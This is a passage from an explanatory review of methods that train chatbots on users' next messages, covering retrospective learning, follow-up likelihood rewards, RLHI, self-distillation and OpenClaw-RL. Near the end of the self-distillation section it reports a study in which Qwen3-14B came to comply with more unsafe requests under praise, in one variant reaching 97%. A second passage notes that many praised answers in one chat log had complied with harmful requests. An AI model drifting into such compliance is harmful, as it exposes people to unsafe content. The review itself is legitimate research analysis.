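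The annotators had trouble with dissatisfaction too. Before they discussed their disagreements, their kappa was 0.54 for dissatisfaction and 0.70 for satisfaction. GPT-4's agreement with their final labels was almost as high, at 0.50 and 0.69, so a better model might not help much unless the definitions also become clearer.

Shi and colleagues turned the complaints into 20,281 pairs of replies for training. In the main version, the worse reply was the one that drew the complaint. GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted and used the summary to write a better reply. Because some users want harmful things, the researchers also told it to keep the reply safe. In a sample they checked, more than 70% of GPT-4's new replies fitted the users' preferences, compared with about half of those written by smaller models. GPT-4 also judged the sample, so it may have favoured its own replies.

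Some complaints only express a preference, such as wanting a spicier stew. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, which counts as a correction under the five categories. They used a language model to classify whether each piece of negative feedback should apply to everyone who makes the same request. Only 47.9% was classified that way, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of the model's classifications.

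### Refinements and follow-ups

A simpler scheme sorts messages by what the user is trying to do. *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics* (Chugh, Mone and colleagues, 2025) proposes having a language model divide next messages into two classes. A "refinement" tries to fix a failure in the last reply and counts against it, while a "follow-up" shows that the reply met the user's goal and counts in its favour. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that further questions can show that an answer was good enough to make the user curious, while repeated rephrasing suggests the opposite.

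This makes much more of the log usable, because people move on to another question far more often than they say thanks. It also rests on a bold assumption, since a user who asks something else may have been satisfied, may not have noticed an error, or may have decided the first question wasn't worth pursuing. Shi and colleagues were more cautious. Their prompt had separate labels for comments on the last reply, refinements, continuations and new topics, and they looked for satisfaction separately.

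### A conversation with five reactions

Suppose the user who wanted the stew sends five messages and then stops. The chatbot has replied to each one, so feedback on the first four replies can be read from the user's next message, but feedback on the fifth has to be read from the user's silence.

In the second message, the user says that chicken stock isn't vegetarian and asks for vegetable stock instead. A language model can easily recognize this as a correction. A keyword rule could miss it, and a satisfaction estimator might detect that the user is unhappy without identifying the stock as the reason.

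After the new recipe, the user asks how long the stew should simmer. If the recipe left out the time, the question is a request for clarification and shows that the reply was incomplete. If the user is only making sure they read the recipe correctly, there is nothing to fix. An extractor that sees only the user's messages can't tell which case it is, because it can't check the recipe.

The chatbot correctly answers that the stew needs 50 minutes, and the user writes, "That's too long. What can I make in 20?" The user has learned that there isn't enough time and is asking for a different dish, so in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' terms the message contains no feedback. It could be mistaken for a complaint, and a crude classifier might even take "too long" to mean that the reply was too wordy. Counting the message as negative feedback would teach the chatbot to give shorter cooking times.

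If the chatbot suggests a quick chickpea curry and the user asks what to serve with it, the user's message fits none of the five categories. Chugh and colleagues' scheme would probably classify it as a follow-up and reward the curry recipe. That seems right, because a user who asks about side dishes has probably accepted the suggestion.

Suppose the chatbot's last reply suggests rice, and the user cooks the curry and never writes again. The reply succeeded, but Pang and colleagues' "replied" rule would mark it as bad. Ponnusamy and colleagues' rule would count it as a success because the chatbot hadn't failed to handle the request. The log would look the same if the user had disliked the whole plan and ordered a pizza instead.

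### When the user leaves

A log doesn't record that someone has left, so developers have to infer it from a gap between messages. Ponnusamy and colleagues allowed 45 seconds, which suits a voice assistant because people usually repeat a failed command straight away. Someone using a chatbot may spend several minutes reading a reply or an hour cooking from a recipe in it, so a short window would wrongly count them as having left. A longer window delays the result, and a message that arrives the next day may have little to do with the last reply.

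The window can also cause a complaint to be missed. If Alexa plays the wrong song and the customer says "stop" a minute later, the interruption belongs to a new session by Ponnusamy and colleagues' definition, so the original request would seem to have succeeded.

Researchers who study web search have the same difficulty interpreting people who leave a page of results without clicking anything. The results may have been useless, or the page itself may have answered the question, for example by showing the weather forecast. Researchers call the second case "good abandonment". It is probably common with chatbots, because the answer is normally in the reply and there is nothing to click.

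How much a departure reveals depends on how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave:

P(satisfied | left) = P(left | satisfied) × P(satisfied) / P(left).

A user leaving without sending another message can be weak evidence for or against the reply, depending on whether satisfied or dissatisfied users are more likely to leave. Suppose 80% of replies satisfy the user, and half of the satisfied users leave straight afterwards. If 30% of the dissatisfied users also leave, the chance that a departing user was satisfied rises to 87%. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, the chance is still 80%, so leaving is not evidence either way. If 70% of them leave, it falls to 74%.

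Ponnusamy and colleagues used Alexa's last response to judge whether a customer who left was satisfied. A customer who leaves after "Sorry, I can't find the artist" has probably given up. Chatbot replies contain fewer such clues, because many of the worst ones sound like good ones. The recipe that wrongly included chicken stock contains no apology, so this method would count a user who noticed the mistake and left because of it as satisfied.

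The log records how many users left but not how many of them were satisfied. A developer could ask a random sample of users for a rating just after a reply and see which of them then leave, although the most frustrated users may be the least likely to answer.

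## How does a reaction change the model?

Developers can turn a reaction into a score and make high-scoring replies more likely, or they can use the content of the message to work out what the reply should have been. If a user objects that chicken stock isn't vegetarian, a low score makes the whole recipe less likely, including the parts that were fine, while a method that uses the content can target the stock. Such methods get more information from each complaint, but they depend on a model to interpret it, and most of the evidence for them comes from automated judges or simulated users. Both kinds of method change the chatbot itself, unlike Pang and colleagues' experiment.

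### Scores from live players

*Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration that bare scores can teach a model. The study paired paid players with a model that could process images and text, and had them play a game. Both saw the same ten abstract shapes, one of which might look like a bat to one person and a star fighter to another. The player knew which three to five shapes were the targets and described them over several turns. The model selected and deselected shapes until it had exactly the targets or had used up its 20 turns. It started with training on only 25 games between humans.

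After each round of about 330 games, an unmodified copy of the same base model read the conversations and labelled each selection by what the player said next. "Good" or moving on to the next shape counted as positive, and "no" or "undo" counted as negative. The researchers then retrained the model and sent it back to the players. Cursor's makers now run the same cycle with their coding tool.

Chen and colleagues tried three ways of learning from the labels. In the reinforcement learning version, a positive label was worth 1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −0.1. The update for a selection *y* in context *x* was

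*c* × *R* × ∇ log π(*y* | *x*),

where *R* is the reward and ∇ log π(*y* | *x*) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make *y* more likely. For positive rewards, *c* is 1. For negative rewards, *c* is the selection's current probability divided by its probability when the model made it, so the push weakens as the selection becomes rare. Without this weight, a complaint could go on pushing the model away from a selection it had already stopped making, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit.

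The simplest version, which trained the model to imitate only the selections with positive labels, did best. Over six rounds, the share of games the model won rose from 31% to 82%. To check whether players had simply become better at giving instructions, the researchers brought the original model back for the final round, where it won 33% of its games.

Adding the negative labels made the results worse. Chen and colleagues point out that a complaint rules out only one of a great many possible selections and doesn't identify the right one. Overall, the labels agreed with human annotators a little over 60% of the time. But more than 90% of the selections labelled positive had drawn a positive or neutral reaction, so the labelling mistakes mostly removed good examples from the training data and seldom added bad ones.

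Hancock and colleagues had found the opposite with small talk, where a chatbot did worse on their test after learning to imitate its own replies to workers who seemed satisfied. The results probably differ partly because the players could check every selection against the targets, while someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe or a diagnosis often can't check the answer. Chen and colleagues also think the model probably lost some of its other abilities as it specialized in the game.

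### Scores from imagined reactions

A reply that nobody has read has no next message to compute a reward from, so *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) uses a language model to estimate how probable various reactions would be. The researchers wrote 10 positive and 10 negative messages for each of three qualities: whether the reply was understandable, whether it was engaging and whether it followed instructions. For understanding, one positive message is "That makes perfect sense!" and its negative counterpart is "That makes no sense!"

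The score for one quality is

*s*(*x*, *y*) = (1/10) Σ log P(*m*⁺ | *x*, *y*) − (1/10) Σ log P(*m*⁻ | *x*, *y*),

where *m*⁺ runs over the positive messages, *m*⁻ runs over the negative ones, and P is the probability that the language model would write that message next. The final score is the average for the three qualities. To take invented numbers, suppose that after a clear recipe the positive messages have an average log probability of −9 and the negative ones −12. The recipe scores 3. If the averages after a muddled recipe are −11 and −10, it scores −1.

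The subtraction makes the score much more accurate. Using the full score, the researchers picked the better of two replies 66.4% of the time on average across eight test sets. With only the positive messages, accuracy fell to 54.7%, barely better than guessing, and with only the negative ones it was 57.5%. The probability of a sentence depends on many things besides the quality of the reply, such as how chatty the conversation is, and the subtraction presumably cancels some of this out.

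The idea comes from dialogue evaluation, where Mehri and Eskenazi in 2020, and De Bruyn and colleagues in 2022, used the likelihood of follow-up messages to grade chatbots automatically. The new step was to train on the grades. A model wrote several replies to each of 100,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring reply to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one.

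The researchers tested the result on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge whether replies are better than GPT-4's and corrects for the advantage of longer answers. The win rate of Meta's Llama-3-8B rose from 28.7% to 33.2%, while that of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B fell from 29.7% to 28.8%. Both reached about 34% when the researchers first trained the scoring model on 100,000 written critiques that GPT-3.5 had reworded to sound like a user. Llama reached 41.4% when the same method used scores from ArmoRM, a conventional reward model trained on about a million annotated pairs.

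So a language model's guesses about people's reactions are a usable reward, though a weaker one than a large set of human and AI judgements. The experiments included no reactions from real users. They show how much a language model has already learned about how people respond to good and bad replies, and anything false it has learned, for instance that people thank chatbots for sounding confident, would distort the reward.

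Peng and colleagues trained their reward model on real next messages. They sorted the messages into ordered grades so that the model could learn which reactions were better. Most messages contained no open feedback, so they added a step to find signs of approval in those messages. Another step identified justified safety refusals, since users whose harmful requests are refused may well complain. The reward model matched or beat conventional ones, and both extra steps helped.

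### Rewriting the reply

A complaint often contains enough information to fix the reply. Jin and colleagues use that information in a method called reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). They take the messages in which WildChat users tried again and gave feedback, about 26.5% of all user messages, and have a model use the feedback to revise the earlier reply. The revision and the original then become a pair for DPO. Shi and colleagues had built similar pairs using improved replies written by GPT-4, whereas in RLHI the model being trained, Llama-3.1-8B, revises its own replies.

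RLHI also gives the model a persona, a short description of the user's tastes that a language model writes from the user's past conversations. If *u* is the persona, *y*⁺ the revision and *y*⁻ the original, training maximises

log σ(β [log π(*y*⁺ | *x*, *u*)/π₀(*y*⁺ | *x*, *u*) − log π(*y*⁻ | *x*, *u*)/π₀(*y*⁻ | *x*, *u*)]).

Here π₀ is the model before training, so each fraction measures how much more likely a reply has become. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply the training separates the two replies. The user's complaint, *m*, doesn't appear in the formula because the model has to learn to give the better reply before anyone complains.

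Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on ChatGPT's replies, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies based on the surrounding conversation. As a result, the users' complaints were about ChatGPT replies that were no longer in the data. For example, if ChatGPT had put chicken stock in the stew and Llama had not, the user would be objecting to a mistake that wasn't in Llama's reply.

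An OpenAI model compared each model's replies with ChatGPT's originals and judged which the user would prefer, given that user's history. The untrained Llama won 32.5% of comparisons, and RLHI raised this to 52.0%. When Llama wrote its second attempt without seeing the feedback or its first reply, the same training still raised the win rate to 46.3%. By this measure, the user's message accounts for about 6 of the 20 points gained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it accounts for almost none of the gain. The untrained model scored 20.9%, and the trained model scored 35.2% with the feedback and 34.7% without it.

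Much of the remaining gain seems to come from filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded revisions that an existing reward model scored below the original, and applied a further quality filter to the data. Training improved the judged win rate by 23.4 points with these filters and by 2.5 points without them. Users send unclear prompts, contradict their earlier requests and sometimes push for harmful answers, and the filters keep much of that out of training. RLHI therefore reduces the need for new labels but still depends on a reward model built beforehand.

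A second variant covers requests that drew no feedback. Llama writes 64 replies, the reward model scores each one using the user's persona, and the best and worst form a pair. This variant doesn't use the reaction to a reply, and the user's messages in other conversations affect the training only through the persona. The variant won 51.3% of the comparisons with ChatGPT, against 47.9% for the same training without personas. It also scored 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, much higher than the rewrites. Training without personas reached 77.0% there, so almost all of that gain comes from the reward model.

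Ten participants each judged 50 replies, and they also preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama, in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. Training on conversations from 1,268 people improved the model more than training on the same amount of data from 10 people.

Jin and colleagues had no real conversations for a test on reasoning, so they simulated users who responded to 10,000 faulty solutions to maths problems by pointing to the bad step without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, even though two of them weren't mainly about maths. The simulated users always located the error correctly because they worked from human annotations of each step.

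DPO on the pairs also beat simply imitating the better replies, so the rejected replies helped here, whereas they did harm in Chen and colleagues' game. The two findings are consistent if a bad example is useful mainly when it is paired with a better one.

### Self-distillation

Kleine Buening and colleagues reuse the reply the user saw instead of rewriting it. The model computes probabilities for that reply twice. The first time, its prompt contains only the conversation, *x*, as when it answered the user. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message, *m*, and an instruction to use it as a guide. The second set of probabilities is the hindsight policy, π(*y* | *x*, *m*). Training moves the ordinary policy towards the hindsight policy, so that the model answers new users more as it would have answered this user if it had known what that user would say next. Researchers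 call this self-distillation because distillation normally trains one model to imitate another, and here the model imitates itself.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At a given point in the reply, let *p*(*v*) be the ordinary probability of token *v* and *q*(*v*) its probability in hindsight, after the same earlier tokens. A standard measure of the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

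*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)],

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Training holds *q* fixed and adjusts the model to shrink *D*. The gradient of *D* is

∇*D* = Σ ∇*p*(*v*) log [*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)] + Σ ∇*p*(*v*).

Probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and the last sum vanishes. Since ∇*p* = *p* ∇ log *p*, the step that reduces *D* is

−∇*D* = Σ *p*(*v*) ∇ log *p*(*v*) × log [*q*(*v*)/*p*(*v*)].

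This has the same form as a reinforcement learning update, with the final logarithm in the place of the reward. For the *i*-th token of the reply, that factor is

*A*ᵢ = log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *m*, earlier tokens) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens)].

Reinforcement learning researchers call such a quantity an advantage. If the user's message makes a token look more likely, the advantage is positive and training reinforces the token; if less likely, training suppresses it. The software calculates the advantage only for the tokens in the reply, which gives the right update on average as long as the model wrote the reply itself.

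In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability without the message | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.1 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.4 |
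| water | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.5 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.0 |

The comma receives nearly all of the penalty because the reply went wrong there. Its advantage is log(0.02/0.60), or −3.4. Once the comma is there, "water is" is about as likely as before. A single score of −1 for the whole reply would also have penalized "YES", which was a good answer.

The same thing happens with longer replies. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, words such as "Hey" and "Quick" got strongly negative advantages. When the user changed the subject and asked for 27 times 4, the advantages were close to zero. This is useful because most next messages contain no explicit feedback. But the calculation doesn't distinguish one person's taste from a factual correction, so in a chatbot with many users, one user's request would make everyone's emails slightly more formal.

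### Results and assumptions of self-distillation

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 conversations from Shi and colleagues' collection, which contains the WildChat conversations with signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the replies, so the four models learned off-policy, from people's reactions to other chatbots, and the calculation only approximated the one above.

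Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. Its score rose from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 14.0% to 15.5% on a set of hard maths and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on the hard prompts. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained less than 2 points on every test. When trained instead on a random sample of WildChat, Qwen3-8B kept about half of its AlpacaEval gain and dropped to 13.4% on the hard prompts.

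Many of these changes are small enough to be chance. A check on where the gains came from is more convincing. Training Qwen3-4B only to imitate the GPT-4 replies in the logs lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%. The gains must therefore have come from the users' messages or the way the method used them, not from copying GPT-4.

The method looks much stronger at learning one person's tastes. In tests with a simulated user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly answers, a judge preferred the trained model to the original more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200. When the user's tastes were reversed, the model soon adapted. The same language model played the user and judged the results, and it had instructions to ignore factual accuracy. The abstract that Kleine Buening and colleagues published at ICML, a machine learning conference, presents the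 personalisation results and no longer mentions the WildChat benchmarks.

Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, object that this kind of training leaves it unclear which preferences a model has learned. In their version, the model keeps a written list of guesses about the user, rates its confidence in each from 1 to 5, and revises the list during the conversation. With simulated feedback on writing style, plain self-distillation beat the untrained models in 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons, and the best version with written guesses and summaries did so in 88.2% to 92.1%. The gain is modest, but a developer can read the list and correct it.

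Kleine Buening and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that self-distillation maximises the user's latent reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), meaning how much the user really values the reply. It rests on two assumptions that they describe as idealised. One is that users choose messages according to the reward they get from them,

P(*m* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*m* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *m*)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The other is that the model treats the message as evidence about the reply, in line with Bayes' rule,

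π(*y* | *x*, *m*) ∝ π(*y* | *x*) P(*m* | *x*, *y*).

If both hold, the advantage of a whole reply, averaged over the messages the user might send, equals *r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*), where *Z* is the factor that makes the message probabilities add up to 1. *Z* depends on the reply, so the reply with the highest advantage may not be the one the user values most.

A deeper problem is that the method works on complaints by breaking the Bayesian assumption. "I said YES or NO only" is a natural reply to a wordy answer but a strange one to a bare "YES". Applying Bayes' rule to that message would raise the probability of the comma, because the answer was probably wordy. The method lowers it because the prompt presents the message as guidance for a new answer. Since the assumption doesn't hold here, the case for the method has to rest on experiments.

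Some later experiments are discouraging. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) tested the underlying algorithm on code, science, tool use and maths, without user messages. The algorithm's gains didn't consistently carry over to new problems. Its updates also pointed in a rather different direction from updates that would directly raise the expected reward, which casts some doubt on the claim about latent reward.

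In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained Qwen3-14B on 20 harmful requests that it at first refused or answered safely. Simulated users praised the refusals and did not pressure the model to comply. Even so, the share of unsafe questions it complied with, measured on a separate set of 440, rose from 31% to as much as 55%. That share reached 64% in a variant where the model learned from replies it had written with the user's comment already in the prompt.

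These are peak figures, because the researchers picked the point in training where the model did most harm. The effect doesn't depend on what the users wanted. In the second variant, giving the feedback "Excellent" on every request pushed compliance to 97%, and the irrelevant remark "I like Owls" also raised it sharply. Randomly chosen harmless requests didn't cause the problem, though some specially selected ones did. Kleine Buening and colleagues had warned that users might steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. It now appears that friendly users can do so without trying, at least when the training repeatedly uses harmful requests.

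### A vote and a hint

Wang and colleagues built OpenClaw-RL to get both a score and a correction from the same message. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. A judge model reads each reply together with the next message several times and votes +1, 0 or −1, and the majority becomes the score. The judge also decides whether the message contains a usable correction. If so, it boils the correction down to a short hint, such as "use vegetable stock", and the system compares the model's token probabilities with and without the hint. The training loss is the sum of the two parts,

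*L* = *L*(score) + *L*(hint).

The two parts complement each other because the judge can vote on any reply that gets a reaction, while hints are rarer but give guidance on each token.

Writing a separate hint also helps when the raw reaction is uninformative. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes an agent that makes up a customer's identity details and tries to look them up. The software returns only a message that it can't find the user. A hint based on what happened later in the task directs the training to the point where the agent invented the details. Those reactions came from software rather than chatbot users, but people can be just as terse.

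Bad hints can ruin the training because they pull the model towards text it would almost never write. When there are several candidate hints, Wang and colleagues choose the one that changes the model's most likely tokens the least. They also cap the difference in log probability for each token. In the tests with personal agents the cap was 1, so the comma's −3.4 would have counted as −1. In another test, on tasks that used software tools, replies grew longer during training. By the end, half of the replies hit the length limit without the cap, compared with a fifth with it.

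All the personal-agent results come from simulated users, which a larger language model, Qwen3-32B, played. A student wanted homework answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took before the agent's opening reply suited the user three times in a row:

| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each |
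|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory system without training | 14.5 | 15.1 |

The combination clearly beats either part alone. But with a separate model for each user, it is no faster than a system that stores notes about the user and leaves the model unchanged. The preferences were also easy to satisfy, while real people often want things that are harder to count. The teaching assistant considered any grading under 100 tokens insufficient, and the student objected to features such as bold type and numbered lists.

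### What each method needs and discards

| Method | Source of the reactions | What it needs | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective learning | Live players | A model that can tell approval from complaint | What a complaint says; in the best version, every complaint |
| Follow-up likelihood | A language model's predictions | A model that knows how people tend to respond | Anything a real user wrote |
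| RLHI rewrites | WildChat users | A model that can repair its reply, and a reward model to check the repair | Praise, silence and rejected repairs |
| RLHI with personas | Users' past conversations | Enough history to describe each user, and a reward model | The reaction to the reply itself |
| Self-distillation | WildChat users and simulated users | A model that can interpret the message | Silence |
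| OpenClaw-RL | Simulated users | A judge that can vote and write hints | Silence, and any detail outside the vote and the hint |

Self-distillation retains the most information from the user's reaction because it uses the whole message, but it also checks that information the least. It has no separate model to judge whether the user is right, which saves compute but means that a confident, mistaken correction can enter training as easily as a sound one. RLHI's filters come closest to a safeguard, although a reward model may share the user's mistake.

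None of this helps when a user thanks the chatbot for a vegetarian stew recipe that includes chicken stock. Retrospective learning would train the model to imitate the recipe. The RLHI rewrites would skip it because the user didn't complain. Self-distillation would rely on the thanks alone, which don't indicate any problem with the stock. OpenClaw-RL's judge would probably score the recipe +1. If it did detect the stock, the correction would come from the judge and not from the user.

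## Does the next message reveal whether the reply was good?

The next message only partly reveals whether the reply was good. A complaint often points to something that needs fixing, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the reply was good, because many users don't notice mistakes or don't mention them. Researchers disagree about whether training on the content of complaints improves models. Liu and colleagues found that it mostly helped on short questions and hurt on long ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that complaints are very useful and that automatic judges miss the improvement.

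The answer matters because reward models treat reactions as measurements of quality. Peng and colleagues grade a reply 1 if the user rejects it, 2 if the user corrects it, 3 for positive engagement and 4 for explicit satisfaction. Their reward model then predicts the average grade,

*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *k* × P(grade = *k* | *x*, *y*),

where *k* runs from 1 to 4. The vegetarian stew with chicken stock gets a 4 from a user who says thanks and a 2 from one who points out the stock. Its average therefore depends on how many users spot the mistake.

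### Mistakes that nobody mentions

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. Three language models tagged each turn with signals such as user frustration, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, used the tags to classify each conversation as a failure or not. It labelled 63% as failures. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The failure was visible in 12% and partly visible in the other 9%.

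These figures imply that 57% of the conversations with no overt sign of trouble had failed, not much lower than the 63% for all conversations. A developer who took the lack of a complaint as approval would have been wrong more than half the time.

In 63% of the conversations, the user wrote only one message, so there was no next message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share of failures was 50%, compared with 79% overall. The labels may also contain errors, because they came from a language model. A second model agreed with 94% of them, but two models can make the same mistake.

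The chatbots in WildChat are old, so Potts and Sudhof had newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw the new answers, so this test can't show how often people complain about today's chatbots.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often run the code and see that it doesn't work. This suggests breaking the chance of a complaint into three parts:

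P(complaint) = P(bad reply) × P(user notices | bad reply) × P(user speaks up | user notices).

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* treats positive signals such as copying similarly. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's coding answers and 20% of its history answers are wrong. If 60% of the people who get a wrong coding answer complain, but only 10% of those who get a wrong history answer do, complaints follow 6% of the coding answers and 2% of the history answers. A reward model trained on the complaints would score the history answers higher on average, even though more of them are wrong.

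Kongsilp could check reactions against the truth because the customer-service test recorded whether the agent had completed each task. Before training, the software that interpreted reactions found approval after 50% of the successful retail tasks and 6% of the failed ones. The pattern was reversed for airline tasks, with approval after 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures. One likely reason is that the right response to some airline customers was to refuse their request. The software found only 34 approvals in total, and a language model played the customers, but the example shows that a reaction can be informative for one kind of task and misleading for another.

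### Who speaks up

The users who react also aren't a random sample. *Feedback by Design* (2026), based on interviews with 16 people, describes barriers that kept even experienced chatbot users from giving useful feedback. Eleven of the 16 were experienced users from technology companies and universities. People with less practice may find it even harder to explain what went wrong.

Unhappy users are also more likely to leave. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023), a study of assistants that predate today's chatbots, shows how much this can distort a survey of active users. Suppose 60 out of 100 users are satisfied. If all 60 return but only 28 of the 40 dissatisfied users do, a survey of the remaining users will show 68% satisfaction. A chatbot trained on its current users' reactions has the same problem, because the people it served worst are more likely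 to have left.

*UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a method for personalising a model, assumes that feedback improves the next reply on average, even though some follow-ups only move the task forward and some users change their minds. The researchers expect this noise to average out over one user's history. That is reasonable for random misunderstandings, but more data doesn't correct for mistakes that the user never notices, because the user's messages never reflect them.

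### Complaints with other causes

Even when a user does complain, the problem may not be in the last reply. Suppose the user who asked for a vegetarian stew notices the chicken stock in the recipe only after moving on to side dishes. The complaint then comes right after a good suggestion of rice. Liu and colleagues assume that feedback is about the most recent reply, and they list this assumption among the limitations of their work.

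The fault can also lie in the user's first prompt. Liu and colleagues scored prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. They scored seven qualities, including how specific the prompts were and how much problem-solving they required. In LMSYS, random prompts averaged 0.31 out of 1, prompts whose answers drew complaints averaged 0.23, and prompts whose answers drew praise averaged 0.18. Many of the praised answers had complied with attempts to get harmful content. Because both complaints and praise in LMSYS tended to follow lower-scoring prompts, a reward based on them partly measures the quality of the prompt.

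In WildChat, the three averages were almost the same, at 0.31 for random prompts, 0.32 for prompts whose replies drew complaints and 0.33 for prompts whose replies drew praise. The prompts in the praise group were less specific than the random ones but scored much higher for creativity, so praise may have been more common after creative writing than after factual questions. Refusals explain little in either collection, because they made up less than 3% of replies and were about equally common whether the user complained, praised the reply or did neither.

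*Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a workshop version of the same research, claims that the usefulness of feedback depends largely on the quality of the first prompt. The conference paper's abstract omits this claim. The comparison of prompts doesn't establish the claim, because it shows which prompts draw feedback, not which feedback helps a model.

Other complaints are only about taste. Li and colleagues had a language model break real feedback into parts, and about 19% of the parts were corrections that any good answer would need. Another 43% were optional preferences, and 38% gave the model nothing reliable to learn. A second language model rated only about half of the real feedback as relevant, specific and clear enough to act on, compared with 97% of the feedback from simulated users. Results from simulated users therefore probably overstate how much a developer can learn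 from real users.

People have trouble judging this too. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on a large study of ChatGPT use, points out that human annotators barely agreed on the quality of interactions in 149 WildChat conversations (kappa = 0.13). Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed much more (kappa = 0.70) when they only had to decide whether a message contained feedback. Recognising that a user is reacting to a reply seems much easier than telling from the reaction how good the reply was.

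### Training on real complaints

In LMSYS, Liu and colleagues found feedback in 43 of the 74 second messages they read and in 24 of the 25 messages from the fifth onwards. In WildChat, the share was already high at the second message. Most of the feedback in later messages was negative, and praise was rare.

The LMSYS figures are probably too high, because the researchers reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The rise over time may also be due more to who stays in the conversation than to the replies, since people who got what they wanted have less reason to write a fifth message.

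For the training experiment, Liu and colleagues took replies that had drawn complaints and used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to write new ones. They generated one set from the original request, the criticised reply and the complaint, and another from the request alone. For comparison, they also used it to rewrite randomly chosen replies from the request alone. They then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate 20,000 rewritten replies of each kind.

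The models answered 80 two-part questions written by people, from MT-Bench, and 500 questions from WildBench, a harder set drawn from real users' requests. GPT-4 graded the answers. The benchmarks use different scales, and higher is better on both.

| Benchmark and model | Source of training data | Before training | Random replies rewritten | Criticised replies rewritten without the complaint | Criticised replies rewritten with the complaint |
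|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | LMSYS | 6.09 | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 |
| MT-Bench, Vicuna | WildChat | 6.09 | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | LMSYS | 3.09 | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| MT-Bench, Mistral | WildChat | 3.09 | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | LMSYS | 26.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| WildBench, Vicuna | WildChat | 26.0 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildBench, Mistral | LMSYS | −19.0 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
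| WildBench, Mistral | WildChat | −19.0 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the text of the complaint to rewrite replies raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases and made no difference in the other, but it lowered the WildBench score every time and left Vicuna worse on that benchmark than before training. Without the text of the complaint, rewriting replies that had drawn complaints beat rewriting random ones in only two of the eight comparisons, both for Vicuna on MT-Bench.

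Training only on whether the feedback was positive or negative, and ignoring its content, was no better. Liu and colleagues tried this with KTO, a method that makes praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. Vicuna's WildBench score fell to 21.3 with LMSYS data and 24.3 with WildChat data.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models lose points on WildBench for guessing what users want. Its questions are about five times as long as those in MT-Bench and usually state the requirements. Suppose a user asks for a short summary and then complains that it has no dates. The rewritten summary includes dates, but the request in the training data doesn't mention them, so the model may learn to add things nobody asked for. Such additions do little harm when a request is vague, but more when it is precise. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

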